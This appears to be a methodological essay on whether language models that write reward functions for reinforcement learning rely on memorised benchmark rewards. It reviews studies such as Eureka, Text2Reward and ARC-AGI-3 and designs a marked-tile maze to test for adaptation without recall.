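Eureka was also tested on the 2016 Gym Humanoid itself, where its agent reached a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 with the official reward. The test was meant to check whether the method works in another simulator. But the task predates the cut-off by five years, so the date argument doesn't apply to it.

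Comparing Eureka's results on the two benchmarks doesn't show whether it relied on memory. It matched or beat the expert rewards on every Isaac task but on only three-quarters of the newer Bi-DexHands tasks, as we would expect if it did. But its largest gains came on Bi-DexHands, which is evidence against memory. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the quality of their expert rewards. On a Bi-DexHands kettle-pouring task, for example, the expert reward produced a success rate of only 11%, so it was not hard to beat.

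Text2Reward also mixes old and new tasks. Xie and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 on MetaWorld, a robot-arm benchmark from 2020, and ManiSkill2, from 2023. On 13 of 17 tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. That count pools the two benchmarks, and separate counts would have been more informative about memory. For one task, picking up a cube, the generated reward had the same structure as the expert's with different weights. This looks like recall, but the structure may have come from the prompt, which included an example from another task.

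Ma and colleagues also present pen spinning as a "truly novel" task. No one had trained a simulated Shadow Hand to do it before, but the reward problem was much less new. The researchers replaced the cube in the Shadow Hand task with a pen and had the hand move it through a fixed series of orientations. Most of what the new task needs is a reward for turning an object to a target orientation, which GPT-4 could have known from the older task. The researchers also supplied the training plan, which trained the hand on random orientations first and then on the spin. An agent trained on the spin from the start couldn't complete one cycle.

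### Did the search make the rewards look different?

Ma and colleagues concede that many of the Isaac tasks had been "widely used" in research, so GPT-4 might have produced a known reward with superficial changes. To check, they trained agents on Eureka's rewards, calculated both the Eureka reward and the expert reward for each step the agents took, and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak and a few were negative, although these rewards usually outperformed the experts'.

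The paper does not include correlations for GPT-4's first rewards, which a test for recall needs. Without them, we can't rule out that GPT-4 began with a remembered reward and the search changed it into one with a low correlation.

A reward can also have a low correlation with the expert's reward and still be similar in design. In the Franka Cabinet task, where a robot arm opens a drawer, one Eureka reward has a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's. It scores 12 on a scale where training on the success measure alone scores 0 and the expert's reward scores 1. This Eureka reward adds three terms, based on the gripper's distance from the handle, the fingers' distance from the handle, and how far the drawer is open. The expert's reward appears to use much the same quantities. But Eureka's drawer term is exp(20 × opening), which is about 2,400 at the success threshold of 0.39, while neither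 of the other terms can exceed 1. The low correlation may therefore be due more to the extreme scale of the drawer term than to a new idea.

Another published example, a Shadow Hand reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a score 1.45 times the expert's, looks like a programming error that happened to work. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and flipping all four signs gives the same orientation. The code compares the object's numbers with the target's to get a match score d, which is 1 or −1 when the object is exactly on target and 0 when it is half a turn away. The rotation part of the reward should therefore be highest at both d = 1 and d = −1.

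| Match score d | Object's position | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On target | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | On target | 1.65 |

So the agent can earn as much half a turn from the target as in one of the two on-target cases. A comment in the code wrongly describes the calculation as keeping the distance between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues take the negative correlations as a sign that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition. In this case, the search seems to have kept a mistake because the agent trained well with it. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised that line, but the line isn't evidence that it's good at designing rewards either.

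Eureka's rewards also correlated most with the experts' on simple tasks that are common in the research literature, and least on complex, less common ones. Recall would produce this pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest instead that expert rewards for hard tasks are further from ideal, which leaves more room for a different and better reward. A simple task may also have few sensible rewards, in which case Eureka could match the experts without recall.

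The first-round scores are better evidence against recall. On both benchmarks, the best first-round rewards did worse on average than the experts' rewards and overtook them only in later rounds. If GPT-4 could reproduce the expert rewards, at least one of its 16 attempts should have equalled them. One may have done so on a few tasks, such as Cartpole, without this showing in the average. Two rounds of 16 attempts also beat a single round of 32, so feedback helped more than extra guesses. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the success measure, without the values of the separate reward parts, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. Much of Eureka's advantage over the experts therefore came from the search.

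### Later models may have read the answers

The cut-off argument applied to GPT-4 in 2023, but more recent training data may include both benchmarks, the research that uses them and Eureka's winning rewards. Ma and colleagues printed several of those rewards in their appendix and promised to release the rest. Researchers still test new methods on the same tasks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues did so in *MLREF* (August 2026) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the same year. Their method keeps reward terms, such as terms for speed or balance, in a pool that lasts from round to round. Each new reward is a weighted sum of terms from the pool, and if a round goes badly, the system restores the earlier pool. They tested it on 17 tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands. Its average score was 25.2% above the best competitor's on the Isaac Gym tasks and 6.6% above it on the Bi-DexHands tasks. The researchers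 reran both competitors, Eureka and the tree-search method RF-Agent.

Liu and colleagues then replaced DeepSeek with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three of the tasks.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.47 | 10.77 | 86% |
| Block Stack | 0.313 | 0.101 | 32% |
| Bottle Cap | 0.987 | 0.041 | 4% |

With GPT-4o, the system kept 40.9% of its full score on average. Removing any one part of the method caused a smaller loss; without the pool, for instance, the system kept 73.2%. Most of the difference comes from Bottle Cap, where the system almost always failed with GPT-4o. On Block Stack, however, removing any of the three parts the researchers tested hurt more than changing the model.

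DeepSeek, the newer model, may be better at designing rewards, or its training data may have included more about these tasks. GPT-4o is also recent enough to have been trained on both benchmarks, but DeepSeek's training data could include about two more years of public code. The drop with GPT-4o was smallest on Ant, which has had public versions since at least 2016, and largest on the tasks from 2022. A difference in exposure could explain this pattern, but a difference in ability could explain it equally well, because Ant is easy for all these methods. MLREF, Eureka and RF-Agent scored within 0.13 points of one another on it.

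### Familiar tasks on which rewards failed

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often fail to write good rewards for MiniGrid, even though its code has been public for years. This suggests that memory isn't enough. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a one-shot reward from a task description and a short summary of the available variables. An agent then trained on that reward for 3,000 episodes. In a second condition, the agent first trained for 500 episodes, and the model revised its reward after seeing the results, up to three times. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with a fresh reward each time. The table shows average success rates.

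| Task | No shaping | One-shot reward | Refined reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The one-shot reward helped a lot on the larger DoorKey maze. It hurt performance on LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without touching lava, and even on the small DoorKey maze, which agents solve without help.

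Wang and colleagues read the generated code and found two common faults. They call one *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each move forward. Fifty such moves add up to the maximum reward for reaching the goal, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other was getting the environment wrong. The model used variables that didn't exist, or treated MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions when 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward". A few rewards were too small to have an effect.

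MiniGrid's public documentation lists the action numbers, so a model that reliably remembered it would not get them wrong. When the prompt fully described the actions and variables, these errors disappeared from the rewards used for training.

The faults could also spoil a reward that resembled published ones. One of Haiku's first DoorKey rewards gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, close to the published milestone rewards for this maze. But it also gave a small reward for every step the agent spent holding the key. In a 500-episode trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. After Haiku removed the per-step reward and made other changes over several revisions, the agent reached 99% success in full training.

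Refinement raised success on the 8-by-8 DoorKey from 58.3% to 97.6%, but not all of that gain came from learning about the failure. The refinement prompt contained a list of common mistakes, which gave the correct meaning of the action numbers. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the automatic diagnosis and gave Haiku only the training scores, DoorKey fell to 68.6% and KeyCorridor to 11.5%. With the list restored but not the diagnosis, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. So on KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came with advice that people had written about MiniGrid.

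For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the one-shot and refined conditions the same advice and full description. They also added two stronger models.

| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
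| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refinement did better in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The stronger models wrote better one-shot rewards than Haiku on both tasks. As with MLREF, this may be because they are better at designing rewards or because they remember more about MiniGrid.

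### How much depends on which reward the model happens to write?

An average of 58.3% could mean that every DoorKey reward worked a little over half the time, or that some worked almost always and others hardly ever. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five one-shot rewards, using the same five random seeds for each, for 25 runs per task. They then estimated how much of the variation in results came from the reward, how much from training randomness, and how much from neither alone.

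| Task | Reward | Training | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The estimates of the reward's share are rough, with 95% intervals of 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor. The main result is still clear on DoorKey, where the same model with the same prompt writes some rewards that work and some that don't, and retraining the agent hardly changes which ones work.

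Even a little search can therefore hide the failures. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three DoorKey rewards, tried each one briefly and trained fully on the best. The success rate was 92.3%, close to the 93% (1 − 0.417³) expected from three independent tries that each succeed 58.3% of the time. A paper that reported only the 92.3% would leave out that roughly two in five of the model's rewards fail.

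The DoorKey results rule out the simplest memory explanation, that a model will write a good reward for any benchmark it has seen. Memory may still have helped with the rewards that worked. A model could recall a sound scheme in one attempt and get it wrong in the next, which would also produce large differences between rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models were trained on MiniGrid's code or descriptions, and that their experiments don't test new kinds of task.

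### When prior knowledge is the point

Some researchers use a language model for the knowledge about the world it already contains. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, which rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. ELLM is an alternative to rewarding novelty, because an agent can find endless novelty in useless things, such as new arrangements of furniture.

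The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player must gather materials, make tools and survive. At each step, OpenAI's Codex model received a list of verbs and a description of what the agent could see, followed by the question "What do you do?" A program compared Codex's suggestions with a description of what the agent did next and rewarded the agent if they were similar enough. The agent could earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

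ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's 22 achievements per episode without access to the list. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for the correct goals unlocked about nine. One of the novelty methods rewarded the agent for any action the game could express, including nonsense such as drinking a tree. That agent's reward was exact and hand-coded, so ELLM's lead over it probably came from Codex suggesting more sensible goals.

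Codex could have got this sense from general facts, such as that trees provide wood, or from the many guides to Minecraft. Its mistakes give some evidence for each explanation. Some of its suggestions were impossible in Crafter, such as building a house, which is standard in Minecraft. Yet it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which is one of the first steps in Minecraft guides and is also required in Crafter. This omission matters because an ELLM agent gets no reward for a goal that the model never suggests.

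The claim that a language model's knowledge can guide exploration better than novelty does not depend on whether Codex drew on general facts or Minecraft guides. The memorised-task confound could undermine the broader claim that ELLM would guide an agent equally well in a game unlike any that people have written about. Du and colleagues expect the method to help less where common sense is irrelevant or hard to put into words, as in fine control of a robot hand.

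In Housekeep, their other test environment, a simulated robot puts misplaced household objects where they belong. The designers asked people where each object should go and used the answers to define success, so the task itself requires knowledge of human habits. Memory would be a problem only if the model had read Housekeep's answer list. There is little sign that it had, since it recognised between 50% and 88% of the correct placements, depending on the room.

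Motif, also from 2023, applies the same idea to NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. Its reward comes from a language model's preferences between pairs of short messages from the game. Agents trained only on this reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score. Even if the model learned everything it knows about NetHack from players' guides, the experiment shows that written knowledge can become a useful reward, but it can't show how well the model would judge messages from a game without guides.

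## How is a task built that the model cannot have seen?

A new task can rule out memorization as the explanation for a good reward, but a task can be new in several ways, and most of them still leave useful material in the model's training data.

### Five kinds of novelty

The kinds in this table run from the one that excludes least to the one that excludes most.

| What is new | What this rules out | What the model can still recall |
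|---|---|---|
| The layout | A memorised route through one maze | The published reward, the rules and the strategy |
| The names | Recall that depends on a familiar word | The same things, if the model recognises the structure |
| The goal, for a known robot | A published reward for that exact goal | Reward terms from the robot's other tasks |
| A rule | The old strategy and reward, if the new rule breaks them | Every rule and reward term that still applies |
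| The whole game | Anything written about that game | General patterns from other games |

**New layouts.** *KORGym* (2025), a platform of more than 50 games for testing language models, generates new puzzles from random seeds. Each model faces 50 puzzles in the single-turn games. The paper describes the games as novel, but they include Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi, 2048, Tetris and MiniGrid. A model that has learned a Tetris strategy from the web can use it on every seed.

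New names remove the most obvious cue, but a model may still recognise a task by its form. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's older puzzles, which are grids of numbers shown to people as colours. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct colours. A model could also recognise a maze with a renamed key and door, since the maze still has a thing to pick up, a barrier and a goal behind it.

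A task can pair a known robot with a new goal, as *RF-Agent* (2026) does with two goals for Isaac Gym's Ant. The model cannot have seen a ready-made reward for the new goal, but it can still reuse what it has learned about the robot's variables and about rewards for staying upright or saving energy.

**Rule changes.** *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides eleven ready-made rule changes for MiniGrid, sorted by their effect on the shortest solution. The solution gets longer if a door that needed one key now needs two, gets shorter if the door needs none, and stays the same length if it needs a different key. These changes were built to test agents, so the rule switches during training and the agent has to discover the new one. In a test of a language model that writes rewards, the new rule would apply from the start and the prompt would state it.

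A rule change excludes recall only if the familiar reward stops working. Making lava harmless, one of the NovGrid changes, would have no effect in a DoorKey maze, which has no lava. Changing which key fits the door would have more effect. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses language models to write structured rewards, includes a DoorKey function that checks whether the agent is carrying a key of any colour, so a reward based on it would also reward carrying the wrong key. Ideally, the familiar reward encourages a step that the change has made useless or harmful. The change should also be unpublished, which rules out those on the NovGrid list.

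A newly invented game rules out the most prior exposure. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio whose games could not resemble existing ones. The designers could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green meaning "go". Two of their games were too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution takes 200 lines, the games are too alike if a joint program needs 200 lines or fewer.

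An invented game isn't always the best test, however. It differs from any familiar game in dozens of ways, so when a model writes a poor reward for it, the experimenter can't tell which difference was responsible. Changing a single rule in a familiar game excludes less of what the model may have seen in training, but makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure.

### From a claim to a task

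Building a test starts with stating the claim, such as "Given the complete rules and one attempt, this model writes a reward that fits a changed rule, and does not fall back on the reward for the familiar version." The claim specifies one attempt because reward search could find a suitable reward even if the model started from the wrong idea.

What knowledge to withhold depends on the claim being tested. For this claim, the model must not have seen a reward or a strategy for the changed task. It may still know that keys open doors, because the claim is about a model that can use common sense.

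An invented example is an 8-by-8 DoorKey maze with one marked floor tile on the key's side of the wall. The "toggle" action opens the door only when the key is lying on that tile. The agent has to pick up the key, put it down on the tile, open the door and go to the goal. In the ordinary maze, the agent never needs to drop anything.

The familiar reward gives credit for carrying the key, so it favors the wrong action at the crucial step. In the code below, the familiar potential is the one from the DoorKey example at the start, and the adapted potential adds a line for the tile. Both use potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

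```python
def familiar(s):
    if s.episode_over:           return 0.0
    if s.door_open:              return 0.8
    if s.carrying_key:           return 0.5
    return 0.0

def adapted(s):
    if s.episode_over:           return 0.0
    if s.door_open:              return 0.8
    if s.key_pos == s.tile_pos:  return 0.6
    if s.carrying_key:           return 0.3
    return 0.0

def shaping_reward(potential, s, s_next, gamma=0.99):
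    return gamma * potential(s_next) - potential(s)
```

While the agent carries the key, `key_pos` is empty, so the agent can't earn the tile's value just by standing near it. The two potentials give these shaping rewards:

| Step | Familiar | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key from the floor | +0.495 | +0.297 |
| Walk with the key | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Drop the key on ordinary floor | −0.5 | −0.3 |
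| **Drop the key on the marked tile** | **−0.5** | **+0.294** |
| Pick the key up from the tile again | +0.495 | −0.303 |
| Open the door | +0.792 | +0.192 |
| Reach the goal | −0.8 | −0.8 |

For the drop on the tile, the familiar potential falls from 0.5 to 0, so the reward is 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The adapted potential rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the reward is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.294. An experimenter can run the model's reward code on this step and check whether the reward is positive or negative before training any agent.

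The sign test is useful because a final score could miss the mistake, since an agent with the familiar potential may still learn the task eventually. If it never drops the key, it loses 0.005 at each step and 0.5 when time runs out, because the potential then returns to zero. With discounting, these losses add up to 0.5, the same as the penalty for dropping the key at once, so keeping the key has no advantage in the long run. But early in training, the agent receives a large penalty immediately after dropping the key and almost none after keeping it, which could discourage it from dropping the key as the task requires. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) notes that potential-based shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up.

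Free-form rewards can do worse. Claude Haiku wrote a bonus for holding the key in DoorKey. At 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, a bonus like this is worth up to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. In the marked-tile maze, the agent would have to give up this bonus to open the door.

### Predictions to fix before the test

Real models won't always write a potential, so the predictions must also cover other forms of reward. With the milestone bonuses in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, the drop on the tile earns nothing. Once the agent has the key, a bonus of 0.01 for each square towards the next target leads it to the door instead of the tile. A reward of zero for the drop therefore counts against adaptation here too.

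The reward for dropping the key on the tile can also be positive for the wrong reason. If the door unlocked as soon as the key touched the tile, a remembered bonus for unlocking the door would arrive at the drop, and the reward would look adapted. The illustration therefore makes the lock depend on the later "toggle" action. A reward function that gives a bonus for every drop would also pass a test on one step, so the experimenter needs to check the reward for a drop on ordinary floor as well.

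The predictions for the first reward the model writes could be:

- **In the ordinary maze**, the reward is positive for picking up the key and for opening the door. If it usually isn't, the model has trouble with the basic job, and the marked-tile result can't be interpreted.
- **If the model falls back on the familiar reward**, its marked-tile reward is positive for picking up the key and zero or negative for putting it on the tile.
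- **If the model adapts**, the reward is positive for putting the key on the tile, zero or negative for dropping it elsewhere, and gives no profit for lifting and replacing it repeatedly.
- **After training**, agents learn the marked-tile maze faster with the adapted potential than with the familiar one. If they don't, the sign has little practical importance.

The adapted potential also has to break the rule in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* that the total reward for picking up and dropping a key must not be positive, since it gives 0.297 for the pick-up and 0.294 for the drop. Repeatedly lifting the key off the tile and putting it back still brings no net reward. Lifting it gives −0.303, and putting it back at the next step gives 0.294, or about 0.291 after discounting.

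Before querying the model, the experimenter should write down these predictions, how many rewards to request, and what share of those rewards must match the predictions to count as success. One reward is not enough because it could have the right sign by luck.

### Giving the model the complete rules

The other half of the matched pair is an ordinary DoorKey maze with the same room, the same objects and a marked tile that does nothing. The two prompts should differ only in the sentence about the door. In the ordinary version, the agent can open the door while carrying the key; in the changed version, it can open the door only when the key is lying on the marked tile.

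Both prompts need the complete rules, including what each action does, what every variable means, when an episode ends and how the task's own reward works. Otherwise a bad reward may only mean that the model lacked information, as with Haiku's mistakes about MiniGrid's action numbers. But the prompts should leave out the plan. DoorKey's official mission text gives the strategy for the ordinary maze and would mislead the model in the changed one, whereas "Reach the green square" works for both.

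Some researchers withhold the rules. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward writer no task description and lets it learn about hidden objects only as the agent uncovers them, in mazes and a robot task that differ from the public originals. The paper's claim is about discovery. A bad reward in that setting may result from the agent not exploring far enough to find the relevant object, so it isn't clear evidence about reward design.

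A model given complete rules may still not understand them. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) measures understanding separately, by generating quiz questions about an environment from its underlying data, and finds that success at a task is not a reliable sign of understanding. An experimenter could quiz the model the same way here, for example by asking, "The agent carries the key to the door and toggles it. Does the door open?" The correct answer can be taken from the environment's code. The experimenter should ask in a separate conversation, because the question draws attention to the changed rule.

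The quiz helps explain a negative sign at the drop. A model that answers wrongly has probably misread the rule. If its answer is right but it still writes the familiar reward, it read the rule correctly and didn't apply it, which is much closer to what recall would produce.

In the example, success means that the agent reaches the goal before time runs out. Separate code should record this, and the model's reward function should not be able to read or change the result. The prompt should also leave out variables that reveal the task's structure. *RF-Agent* defines success on one of its Ant tasks partly by a variable named `task_phase`, and a model that can see such a variable doesn't have to divide the task into stages itself. The marked-tile prompt therefore gives the positions of the key and the tile but no `key_on_tile` variable, so the model has to work out that comparing the positions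 matters.

### Labels need a trial run

To test whether a model can manage without familiar names, the experimenter also has to rename the key, the door and the tile. Replacing those names with meaningless labels can introduce new problems.

In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) used a text game in which a language model has to open every door in a vault. Examining a door gives the model a shard and the key to a random door. One particular pair of shards combines into a machine that can make the key to any door. To stop the model from relying on what it knew about similar games, they gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new random labels in every episode. They compared three kinds of label, using Claude Opus on 40 identical episodes for each.

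| Labels | Example | Episodes solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The model invented rules and objects |
| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The model lost track of what it held |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | No invented rules or tracking errors |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model responded as though it were playing one. In one episode, it invented a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault, and a "wardbane" to destroy it. It also wrote its own victory messages. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues had already filtered out labels that began or ended with a real four-letter word, so the problem came from how the labels sounded overall.

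Finding this required reading the transcripts, because the scores alone would not have revealed it. The model scored almost as well with nonsense words as with single letters, since it could often open the doors by brute force despite the rules it had imagined.

The same ranking may not hold for reward design. In the vault game, the model had to copy labels correctly over dozens of turns, but when it writes a reward, it can copy each variable name from the prompt into one short program, so random strings might do less harm. Single letters might make the code harder to follow. A small trial on the ordinary maze can settle this. If the model writes a good DoorKey reward with the normal names but not with the new labels, the labels need changing before the real test. The trial should include reading the model's explanations and code comments, where invented rules are most likely to show up.

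File names and headings must also avoid hinting at the goal. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* identifies each game by four characters and keeps its informal name private.

### Matching the difficulty

If the marked-tile maze is simply harder, we can learn little about memory from a lower score there. A program can find the shortest solution to a maze this small by searching every state. Suppose the tile is beside the path from the key to the door. The agent has to turn towards it, drop the key and turn back, which adds three actions. Starting the agent three squares farther from the key in the ordinary maze makes the two solutions equally long. It's easier still to generate many layouts of each version and keep pairs with equal solution lengths.

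Equal length doesn't make the two mazes equally difficult, because an agent acting at random is less likely to solve the changed one. In the ordinary maze, it only has to toggle the door while holding the key. In the changed maze, it also has to drop the key on one particular tile. Marking two or three tiles for the key instead of one would bring the chances of success closer together. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses the NovGrid environments, classifies changes by whether they make the best solution more or less complex *for a given agent*. So the fairest check is to train the experiment's own agent on both mazes with a good hand-written reward and see whether it learns them at about the same speed.

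The chance of random success also affects how much shaping can help. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation accepted a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for opening levels. At that rate, an agent acting at random would have a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of never reaching the goal in the 3,000 episodes that Wang and colleagues allowed. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random episodes without a success. Where possible, the foundation instead mapped a level's states as a graph and calculated the rate exactly. For the first level of one game, it was 1 in 355.

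A designer can also calculate a time limit that is neither generous nor impossible. In the vault game with ten doors, brute force takes about 39 actions on average. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues allowed 47. A player who reserves ten of those for opening the doors has an 80.9% chance of finding all ten keys by brute force. That made brute force feasible but risky, so building the machine was worthwhile.

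There is no standard measure of difficulty. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, finds that researchers have good methods for checking that an environment works correctly but have done much less work on how to measure its complexity.

Before testing any language model, the experimenter should also train agents on the new task with no shaping and with a hand-written reward. Agents should mostly fail without shaping and mostly succeed with the hand-written reward. Of the tasks Wang and colleagues used, the 8-by-8 DoorKey maze easily meets both conditions. The 5-by-5 version is too easy, because agents already solve it without shaping and a good reward has nothing to improve. KeyCorridor is unsuitable because agents usually failed even with the hand-written reward. On that evidence alone,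 a poor result with a model's shaping could mean that the task was too hard for the agent.

A hand-written expert reward seems feasible for a maze, because whoever invents the rule knows the solution and the adapted potential above takes only a few lines. *RF-Agent* calls such a reward "not feasible" for its new tasks, and for a robot, a good one may need weeks of tuning. In that case, a trained agent that succeeds by any method at least shows that the task is possible.

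### Keeping the task unseen

A search for precedents should try many descriptions of the mechanism. For the marked-tile maze, this would mean searching papers, game guides and public code for dropped keys, pressure plates and doors that respond to objects on the floor.

Such a search finds some similar tasks. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a MiniGrid in which the key has a 5% chance of falling onto a neighbouring square after the agent picks it up. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) uses a similar MiniGrid task and gives its reward network three numbers, one of which is how often the agent drops keys. Neither task requires the agent to put the key down to open the door. Puzzle games are a closer match, since many have doors that open when something rests on a pressure plate, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The experimenter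 should record these similar tasks, because they limit the claim that the new task is unseen. A model that writes a good reward for the marked tile might have drawn on examples of pressure plates, but it would still have had to set aside the familiar DoorKey reward.

The record should also include the task's creation date, the exact version and knowledge cut-off of each model, and the date of every query. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files and predictions lets outsiders check later that nobody changed them, without revealing their contents.

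One way a private task can leak is through testing itself, because anyone who tests a model through a company's service has to send the task to that company. *ARC-AGI-3* deals with this by keeping 55 games for tests through such services, another 55 under tighter control for its competition, and only 25 in public. Experimenters can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

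A model may also have practised for the private tasks without seeing any of them. If the public examples closely resemble the private ones, a developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train on them. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design, and deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. For the same reason, someone who plans to test models on a marked-tile maze shouldn't publish a marked-square maze first.

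Once the experimenter publishes the task and the rewards that worked, later models may have seen them in training, so testing those models requires a new task. The marked-tile maze can now serve only as a template for new tasks because it has already been published.

### Can a task be too strange?

One objection to new tasks is that a model may fail because the test is bizarre, in which case we learn nothing about its ability. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this objection. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the standard set-up and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around it for games of this kind, but on another game it scored 0% with both.

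Much of the difficulty involved memory during play. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the set-up let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between turns. The early scores were therefore a poor measure of what models could do with unfamiliar games.

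A model that writes the reward once doesn't need to remember hundreds of turns, but an odd format or an unclear rule can still confuse it. The matched pair controls for this, because the ordinary maze uses the same format, labels and code interface as the changed one. If a model writes a good reward for the ordinary maze and passes the quiz on the changed rule, but still penalises the drop on the tile, then an odd format or unclear rule probably doesn't explain the error. The hand-written reward rules out another explanation, that no reward of this kind could have worked.

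A wholly invented game may have no familiar version to compare with, but testing the game on people can partly substitute for that comparison. The foundation had ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game and kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely. This shows that a newcomer can make sense of the game, but not that a reinforcement learning agent can learn it in a reasonable time.

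### Is any task really new?

The opposite objection is that every new task is made of familiar parts. The marked-tile maze has a key, a door and a floor tile, and even the ARC-AGI-3 games use objects that move, collide and fall. A sceptic can always find something in the training data that might have helped.

Any task a designer builds will have some familiar parts, and a task without them would leave nothing to transfer. But the designer can combine the parts so that using them in the usual way gives the wrong answer. In the marked-tile maze, for example, everything a model has learned about DoorKey rewards suggests that the agent should hold on to the key, which is wrong here.

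The experimenter can check that a task is new in this sense by training agents on it with the old reward. The game with the keycard and the lift would fail, because DoorKey's milestones would work there under new names. The marked-tile maze should pass if the familiar potential slows learning there, which is one reason to include that comparison among the predictions.

Still, the marked-tile task differs little from DoorKey. The two potentials above differ by one line and one number, so the tasks are far too alike to count as separate games by ARC-AGI-3's program-length standard. A model that gets the sign right has adapted a familiar reward to one new rule. To test how much further its ability extends, an experimenter could build a series of mazes that change one rule, then two, then how the goal works. Each maze would have its own hand-written reward and a familiar version of equal difficulty.

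## What happens to language-model agents when names or rules are changed?

Researchers have tested the effect of changed names or rules more often on language models that plan, act or infer how an environment behaves than on models that write rewards. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) paired eleven familiar tasks with versions that changed one assumption, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10, or predicting the output of Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and the other models usually beat chance on the changed versions but did clearly worse than on the familiar ones. Those models are old, so the size of their drop is weak evidence about current models.

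Mystery Blocksworld changes the names in a planning problem but keeps the rules. In the original problem, Blocksworld, a robot arm restacks blocks, and a file in a formal planning language lists what each action requires and changes. Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with unrelated words, so that picking up a block became "attack". Later versions use meaningless labels. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7". But the relabelled file still opens with the comment "Blocks planning domain" and names the domain "mystery-blocks", so a model could recognise the problem without decoding the labels.

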